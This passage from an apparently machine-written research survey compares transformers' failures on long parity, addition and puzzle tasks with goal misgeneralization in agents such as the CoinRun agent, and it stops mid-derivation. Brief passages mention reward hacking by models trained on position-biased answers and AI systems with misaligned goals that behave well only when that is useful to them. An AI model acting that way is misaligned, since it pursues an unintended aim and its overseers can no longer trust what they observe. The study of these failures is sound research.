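Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on parity strings of up to about 20 bits and tested it on strings of up to 40. Models with 244 million and 64 billion weights failed in much the same way beyond the training lengths. The same happened on a second task, which was to give the final value of a variable in a short Python program. The models became nearly perfect on programs of 3 to 8 operations, the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. Anil and colleagues also trained a model on programs with the lines shuffled, so that it could not follow the order of execution. It did about as well on long programs as the other models, so whatever those models had learned about order did not help there.

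Another experiment kept every parity string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% in that range and about 50% outside it. Despite their pretraining on text, they tended to give one answer when 0s were clearly in the majority and the other when 1s were. A network might behave this way if it counts the 1s but has learned answers only for the counts it saw in training.

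Fine-tuning the models to write out the running parity did not solve the problem. On long inputs they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which every training example had covered. Unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. Anil and colleagues mainly blame the extra symbols, which draw the models' attention away from the relevant bit.

On parity, prompting extended to longer inputs better than fine-tuning did. When parity was described as a series of coin flips, a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights could often follow as many as 20 flips after seeing a few short worked examples, without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with written steps improved its accuracy on short inputs but reduced it on the longest. The pretrained model could thus already apply a step-by-step procedure beyond the lengths in its prompt, and fine-tuning on short inputs replaced that procedure with something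 that extended less well. Prompting did not have the same advantage on the variable task, on which the model had been poor before fine-tuning.

### Copying and looking up

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, asked whether the limits that C-RASP predicts for small transformers survive pretraining. In their lookup tasks, the model has to find a given symbol in a string and return its neighbor. A C-RASP program exists for this if the symbol occurs once or if the model must use its first occurrence, but not if it must use the last, which is a form of the one-bit memory task. Copying has a C-RASP program only if no symbol repeats. The theory predicts no difference between left and right neighbors, or between forward and backward copying.

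Prompted models did not follow these predictions. On strings of 10 to 50 symbols, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though no program exists for that task. They did poorly at finding the neighbor of a symbol's first occurrence, which a program can do. They were also consistently better at finding the neighbor on the right than the one on the left. Pretraining had strengthened some skills more than others. But these models train on documents much longer than 50 symbols, so the copying result is not evidence of length generalization.

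The models made errors when copying paragraphs of scrambled Latin filler text about 500 tokens long. The errors nearly always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. An induction head cannot determine which of those tokens should come next. The models copied passages from new scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped determine the next token.

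Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 symbols, with offsets that covered all the positions in the test. On inputs of 101 to 200 symbols, the model kept 100% accuracy on the six tasks with programs and lost accuracy on the four without. The left-right difference largely disappeared. These results are good evidence that pretraining does not remove the limits, because they controlled the fine-tuning lengths. However, they tested only one fairly small model and counted only runs whose training loss had reached zero.

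Newer models also do much better on some lookups than others. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. At length 100, all three scored above 65% at finding items by content but below 10% at finding them by position. A model that numbered the items in writing could probably avoid many of these errors.

### How language models add

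Pretraining can also change the procedure a network learns. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretrained models represent numbers partly by periodic features, similar to the circles in networks that learn modular addition. Their feedforward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and their attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the features for size and were less accurate. Giving an untrained model the pretrained token embeddings restored its accuracy. A small network trained from scratch is therefore an unreliable guide to how a language model solves the same task.

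In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of certain answers. One, for example, raises the scores of the tokens "5", "05" and "005". Each heuristic is flawed on its own, but several together can produce the right answer. This looks like a shortcut, but the study mostly tested Llama models answering in a single pass, with each number and the answer fitting into one token of up to three digits, so it leaves open how a model adds longer numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found more structure, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

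For longer numbers, the best evidence comes from the models' errors. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell with length in every model that could not run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. In the first, the model misaligned the two numbers, as if it had added 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead of 555,555 and 123,456. In the second, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

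The shifts seem to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The carrying errors looked largely independent, so longer sums may fail more often simply because they contain more close carries. In sums of several numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also traces most errors to carrying. These patterns point more to a model that roughly follows column addition and makes slips than to one that has learned an unrelated rule.

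Asking a model for just the answer does not guarantee a single pass, since models such as GPT-5 can reason in hidden text first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program and was nearly always right. Its errors came from not using the program or miscopying the result.

### The dispute over puzzles

A dispute over written reasoning began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and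 no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving skills that generalize.

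Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Full move lists for the Tower of Hanoi can also exceed the output limit, and some models had written that they would stop to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials.

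The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The second objection, about the token limit, explains less of the collapse. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse happens with fewer disks. A model that stops early gives an incomplete list of moves, but with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40.

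Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but one pair can ferry the others over in turn. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

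Lawsen's test with programs shows that the models could state a procedure that works for any number of disks. As Shojaee and colleagues point out, such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model worked out the solution itself. But it is evidence against the idea that the models knew only a rule for small puzzles. The test does not explain why they could not carry out the procedure.

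### Errors in long execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution separately by giving models both the plan and the necessary facts. The prompt lists words with a number for each. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but it completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

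If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small differences in per-step accuracy therefore produce large differences in how many steps a model can complete, and a sharp drop in performance on long tasks does not imply that the model has passed the limit of a memorized rule.

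However, the error rate was not constant. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the conversation, models that answered directly made more mistakes later. Larger models performed better in long conversations but were no less affected by earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by the wrong totals.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. A model's limit when answering directly can therefore be hundreds of times lower than its limit with reasoning on the same kind of task.

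Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula gives accuracy as a function of the task's length *c*, with a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which the model can go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200, even though the model uses the same procedure at all three lengths.

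Raju and Netrapalli fitted the formula to about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied, and it matched most of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The fit is only indirect evidence about attention, because a version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fits about as well. The main exception, ordinary addition, is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with length, but the formula fit when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different algorithms at different lengths, in which case its failures on ordinary addition are not all slips in one procedure.

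### Running the procedure as code

Models from 2026 still fail at long exact computations when they have to do them in writing. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 a task related to parity. A hidden rule consists of many terms, each of which is on when a switch bit and three particular data bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. Given the first terms and 32 examples, the model has to find the three data bits of the next term, for which there are 220 possibilities. It must first remove the effect of the known terms from every example, which with 255 terms means 8,160 small checks. Both models used high reasoning effort, with these results:

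| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The code the models wrote worked at all these sizes, so they could evidently specify a correct procedure. An experiment with two smaller Qwen3 models suggests that the difficulty was in executing it. After each model had solved a step with code, Koplow and colleagues switched off the code tool, left the working program in view, and asked for the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about chance, and three more attempts did not help.

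These length failures do not imply a general limit on reasoning. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite reported solutions to open problems, such as the one OpenAI published in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as a sign that models have some capacity to reason beyond their training data. A single error in a long sum makes the answer wrong, but a proof can require few exact steps of any one kind, and a model can check and revise it.

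Performance also declines on long tasks when models have tools. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which simulates scientific investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short investigations but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a scripted solver solved 13. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones, though the drop was smaller when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent. These longer tasks also require more memory and planning, so the declines are weak evidence about shortcuts.

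### Unknown training data

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a language model's failure is evidence of a shortcut, because they don't know which inputs the model trained on and got right. A model that fails on 20-digit sums may have seen none in training, or it may have seen many and still add them unreliably. Success is equally ambiguous, because the model may have trained on sums of that length. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the models they studied, since they did not examine the pretraining data.

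The same uncertainty affects comparisons between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but not a River Crossing puzzle of 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them. That is plausible, but without the training data nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from River Crossing being harder for the model.

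Pretraining also does not train a model on one exactly defined task. The text may contain several methods of addition, along with wrong sums, and a model can learn more than one method. The prompt then influences which method the model uses, as LaMDA's coin flips and Gemini's digit-by-digit addition suggest. A failure under one prompt is therefore evidence about the method the model used for that prompt, and another prompt may elicit a better one.

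Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by fine-tuning on known lengths, as Veitsman and colleagues did, which fixes the range of training lengths for at least the last stage. They can also generate rules at random, as Koplow and colleagues did. This makes memorized answers very unlikely, though it does not show how much practice a model has had with computations of that length. A third method is to compare problems of the same length. For example, two 20-digit addition problems can differ in how many columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model fails mainly on problems with many such columns, unfamiliarity with 20-digit numbers does not fully explain the failures.

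## What the results suggest about goal misgeneralization

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use agents in simple games. As with small networks trained on parity or addition, the experimenters know everything the agent encountered in training. They can therefore build a test in which the intended goal and another goal that fit the training equally well require different actions. This is similar to using a distinguishing input, on which two algorithms that fit the same training data give different outputs.

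### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

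The success rate alone can hide goal misgeneralization, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way through the level. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

The agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to go to the wall where the coin always stood. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The training method also uses a critic to estimate future reward, and its estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chose actions had thus learned different substitutes for the coin.

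In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training data, in which yellow things and lines had always coincided.

The results of these experiments were consistent across seeds, unlike those of the sorting networks, which split into two types. This consistency suggests a strong inductive bias. But in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels was enough to overcome the bias, and the agent went for the coin far more often.

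### Asking for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization broadly enough to cover systems without rewards or game worlds. It occurs when a model in a new situation has the capabilities the intended task requires, but fails to do the task and instead behaves consistently with some other goal. A model counts as capable of a task if a prompt or a little further training would quickly get it to do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

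Shah and colleagues' language-model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. They prompted it with ten worked dialogues in which it evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, after asking the user for their values. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. A test that only made the expressions longer would have missed this failure, because it occurs on shorter ones.

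Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is a length test. An agent in a grid world earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are useful, and then ran it for 200 steps. In the longer runs, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The extra steps mattered because they led to a situation that was rare in training, much as longer parity strings lead to unfamiliar counts. Here, however, the agent remained competent and collected shields efficiently even when they were no longer useful.

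A third example shows both kinds of failure in one agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that partner through the obstacles. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

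Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they note that such examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later measured how often training must include levels that separate the intended goal from a shortcut. They trained agents in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and in the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. The share of training levels that separate the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with zero as a further condition. They tested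 the agents only on levels that separate the goals.

With standard training, which draws levels at random, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the wrong goal until the wrong and intended goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the dish world, 1% was enough.

A few training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one may not help. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The same reasoning applies to parity strings with far more 1s than usual, which are so rare in training that getting them wrong barely lowers a network's average accuracy.

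Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods choose those levels more often. In the corner world, all of them led agents to the right goal when 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals. The most flexible method, given the exact maximum return for each level, succeeded in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 did.

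Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the available levels. Real training falls short of this guarantee. In the key world, the most flexible method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the maximum return from experience. If no training level separates the goals, the method must be able to create levels that do, and it needs a correct reward on them. That reward is easy to provide for parity or addition, but it may be the hardest condition to meet for tasks whose right answer people cannot easily judge.

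### The same gap in the training data

Those who link length failures to goal misgeneralization start from underspecification. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data. If the data do not determine what a network computes, good results in training and testing do not guarantee that it will behave well elsewhere. They conclude that alignment needs a science of how data shape a network's internal structure.

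The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly argues in its *Learning Theory* research agenda that inductive bias, rather than training performance, governs how a model acts on new inputs. AISI asks how much the outcome depends on random initial weights, citing the study of repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues. It also asks for the simplest toy settings in which failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most probable outcome of training; parity on long strings is an obvious candidate.

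Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the argument as a lemma. They call a training environment ambiguous if the intended objective and another one favor exactly the same behavior in all training situations. If a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in those situations, it may produce one that optimizes the other objective in new situations. The lemma does not establish how likely this is. In practice, a training method does not select at random among the agents that fit, and the sorting experiments showed that a small change in the initial weights can change which one it produces.

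*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) goes furthest, proposing to reduce alignment entirely to generalization. It defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, so the problem includes cases where the feedback is wrong. Experiments with exact tasks normally have no wrong feedback, so they can inform only the part of the problem that remains when the feedback is right.

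This argument seems correct but limited. The parity networks and the CoinRun agent both show that a system can receive correct feedback and get excellent training results, yet still behave badly later. But that is true of every learned system on every task. We could learn something more specific about goals from the parity results only if the same biases affected both.

### When a simpler solution wins

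Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose one such bias. Suppose training could lead to either a simple solution that is slightly wrong or a complex one that is right. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. A region of similar settings ends up with more probability if it fits the data better or if it is larger. Simple solutions occupy larger regions because more of their weights can change without making the solution worse.

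Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, makes this precise. It measures a solution's complexity by a number λ, the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. After *n* samples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple solution is

(λ_complex − λ_simple) · ln *n* − (*L*_simple − *L*_complex) · *n*,

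where *L* is the average loss per sample. The advantage of simplicity grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the advantage of accuracy grows with *n* itself, so accuracy wins in the end.

The complex solution can need many samples to overtake the simple one. Say the complexities are 20 and 50, and the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001. The expression becomes 30 ln *n* − 0.001*n*, and the simple solution stays ahead as long as *n*/ln *n* is below 30/0.001 = 30,000, which holds up to about 386,000 samples. At 100,000 samples the value is 345 − 100 = 245, so the odds overwhelmingly favor the simple solution. At a million it is 414 − 1,000 = −586, and they overwhelmingly favor the complex one.

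A loss difference of 0.001 could arise if the simple solution is wrong on one example in a thousand and incurs one extra unit of loss each time. By the time the preference switches, the simple solution has been wrong on about 386 examples. This may be why a few levels that distinguish the goals are not always enough to change an agent's goal. If no training example separates the solutions, as in CoinRun with a fixed coin or a task with a perfectly reliable cue, the loss difference is zero, and more data of the same kind only strengthen the preference for the simple solution.

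This calculation describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights and need not end where the probability is highest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as partial support. The transformers first approached a solution with low estimated complexity and later settled on one with high estimated complexity, as the formula would imply if training steps play the role of samples. However, the simple solution generalized, while the complex one relied on memorization.

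Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect a preference for simplicity to work against alignment because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so a rule that mostly complies with them may be far simpler than one that fully complies. In the exact tasks used in length tests, the correct solution is often the simpler one. The flipping procedure for parity is shorter than a table of counts, at least when written as a program, and a penalty on description length tended to preserve correct networks. A stronger preference for simple solutions might therefore help networks learn addition but make them less likely to learn human values. If so, whether the preference helps in small exact tasks is poor evidence of whether it helps alignment, even if the underlying mathematics is the same.

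### Errors without another aim

The main objection to the comparison is that most length failures are capability failures. Under the definition Friedl and colleagues use, an agent misgeneralizes its goal only if, in new situations, it is optimal for some other objective and does very badly on the intended one. A network that performs at chance on 200-bit parity strings, or gets scattered digits of a long sum wrong, isn't doing well on any other objective either.

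Some failures are more systematic. On parity strings with unfamiliar counts, for example, the LaMDA models tended to answer according to which symbol was in the majority. This pattern does not fit goal misgeneralization, which requires a goal that also explains the good performance in training, as "run to the end of the level" does for CoinRun. A majority rule could not have produced the models' correct answers to parity questions in training.

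Some definitions of goal misgeneralization are broader than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) introduces it as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data". Taken literally, this covers the parity network too. But it doesn't require the model to be competent, and competence is the reason for treating goal misgeneralization as a separate danger.

The difference also affects which fixes would help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores them. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scores are biased, it becomes better at achieving the wrong goal. In length experiments, sharper attention was enough to repair some of Mohsenvand's networks, which had learned the right comparison. A similar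 improvement in a network that copies a planted cue would presumably make it copy the cue more reliably.

Failing a length test is even reassuring in one sense. AISI suggests that deceptive goals probably require length generalization. Presumably a system with such a goal would have to keep pursuing it over longer stretches than any in training, and a system that fails on long inputs could not.

Planted cues come much closer to goal misgeneralization than ordinary length failures do. For the networks that evaluated expressions, following the cue had always worked in training, and they mostly kept giving the cue's answer once it was wrong. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the term to a similar case. Its language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every training label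 was right, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

Whether such cases satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether the model could quickly learn the intended task. The multiple-choice models probably could, since they are pretrained and recovered at least in part. This is less clear for small networks. Some of Chou and Hoang's networks went back to the cue after mastering the true rule, so they once had the capability. But a network that has only ever copied the cue may never have learned the intended computation. Its failure would then partly reflect a lack of capability, even though its answers are systematic. One could check by training it briefly on examples in which the cue is wrong and comparing its progress with that of a new network.

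### Whether a small network has a goal

Even a network that reliably computes the wrong function may not have a goal in any useful sense. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies, which are rules for what to do, from shortcut reward functions, which are standards for what to bring about. The CoinRun agent has to take different actions in every level to reach the end. The network that copies a number from its trace also has to work out a different number each time, but its last step is always the same, and no one has tested whether the network finds another way when that step is blocked.

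Under behavioral definitions, a system has a goal if that goal predicts what the system does. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a grid, one in which an agent is heading for some square and one in which a device is following a fixed rule that need not lead anywhere. Each explanation assigns the path a probability. The first explanation scored 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and acted at random off it. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

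Such definitions risk becoming empty when applied to a network that reads a string and gives one answer. Any function, even that of a network that has failed completely, can be described as having the goal of producing its own outputs. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the system do nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task, but that leaves open what counts as trivial, and copying a cue is a borderline case.

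Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimizes something predicts its behavior. A mouse walking through a maze toward some cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same walk fits all three goals. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path ends in it, wandering at random counts as optimal pursuit of the black hole.

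That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. Further experiments can narrow down the candidates, as the permeable wall did for CoinRun, even if they never leave exactly one. A goal that predicts behavior in many new situations is useful to know even if it isn't the only correct description.

The best test of this kind so far is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents were then trained to reach another object. The agents had not been taught how to choose between objects, but each test maze contained two. Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

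If an agent has stable preferences, one score per object should predict its choices. Brown and Young modeled the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents thus behaved coherently in situations that training had left open, whereas parity networks often behave incoherently on long strings.

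The scores also depended on the agents' earlier training. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and if the two training objects shared a feature, the agent gave less weight to the second object's new features. Shape usually mattered more than color, although the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues had followed color. It is evidently hard to predict which feature an agent will follow without testing the particular network and task. Coherent choices also do not require planning, since an agent that simply moves toward whatever most resembles its training object would make them too.

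*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a stricter test from psychology, in which researchers change the value or place of a reward, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps going there, they call it a habit. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's run to the right looks like a habit, at least with respect to the coin. The agent might still have the goal of reaching the end of the level. Testing this would require making the end worthless and seeing whether the agent adjusts, but a network with fixed weights may be unable to adjust.

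Internal definitions instead require the system to contain a state that represents the goal and guides its actions. One reason to want such a definition is that behavior can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever doing so is useful to it.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for counting an internal state as a goal. The state must be present before the action begins, produce the same result by different means in different settings, and persist during the action. They tested these conditions on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a programming language model, with prompts that listed several steps to implement, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. In the outputs of 122 attention heads, they found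 a signal that identified the next step at least 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for it began. When they transplanted the signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same step in C++. The signal weakened but stayed recognizable until the step was finished.

This is good evidence that a language model can hold something that works like an intention. But the model still did the next step about as well when Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the text, so those heads are not the only route. The goals also came from the prompt, and the researchers propose that the model keeps a goal active by rereading the instructions at almost every step. The CoinRun agent had no instructions to reread, so any goal it had must have come from its weights, and finding that kind of goal is a different problem.

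Most of the small networks in length experiments could not meet the three conditions even in principle. A network that reads a string of bits and outputs "odd" or "even" has only one way to give its answer, so researchers can't test whether it would reach the same end by other means. The looped network that followed relations between entities comes closer, because it kept a state from step to step that researchers could transplant between runs. But that state recorded which entity the network had reached, which is a measure of progress rather than a goal.

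## Algorithmic tasks as testbeds for learned objectives

Few of the small networks in length experiments have anything that clearly counts as a goal, but they may still be useful for testing methods of finding one. A claim to have identified the objective of a large language model is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. With an exact task, experimenters know which rules fit the training data, and they can sometimes establish which one a network follows.

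### What exact answers make possible

When a task has exact answers, experimenters can write down the intended algorithm and a possible shortcut before training, compute both answers for millions of inputs, and test the network on the inputs where the answers differ. For other tasks, someone has to judge every output and may make the same mistake as the network.

Small networks also take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) used two-layer transformers to study how long training takes to find a solution. One experiment had 46 conditions with 8 to 16 seeds each, or at least 368 runs. Another used 60 seeds per condition, enough to detect a solution that only a minority of runs reach. Some networks are small enough for researchers to read every weight. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) uses such a network,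 with about 12,000 weights and several seeds, to study grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data.

Exact answers can also help test methods of supervision. AISI notes that people can't reliably judge AI behavior in every situation, and asks how large the remaining errors are under methods meant to compensate. For addition, an experimenter could have all the feedback come from a judge who can check only 10-digit sums. The experimenter could then use exact answers, withheld from training, to measure how often the network is wrong on longer sums and whether its errors are concentrated in the sums the judge can't check.

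Another of AISI's open questions is whether researchers could reconstruct a system's internal objectives from saved checkpoints, gradients and training data, and how little they would need to record. Researchers could test such a method blind on exact tasks. They could plant a rival rule in half of a few hundred training runs, hand over the records without saying which half, and count how often the method identifies the rule the network learned.

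### A worked example

In one of Dong's tasks, a network reads a sequence of whole numbers from 0 to 63 and predicts each next number. At some positions, the next number is the sum of the previous *K* numbers, modulo 64. The other positions follow a random process. Suppose *K* is 3 and the sequence begins 5, 9, 2. If the next two positions are both sums, they hold 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 and 9 + 2 + 16 = 27.

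The intended rule is to add the last three numbers. But when two sums stand next to each other, another rule gives the same answer. Write *s*(*t*) for the number at position *t*. Then

*s*(*t*) = *s*(*t*−1) + *s*(*t*−2) + *s*(*t*−3), and

*s*(*t*−1) = *s*(*t*−2) + *s*(*t*−3) + *s*(*t*−4).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

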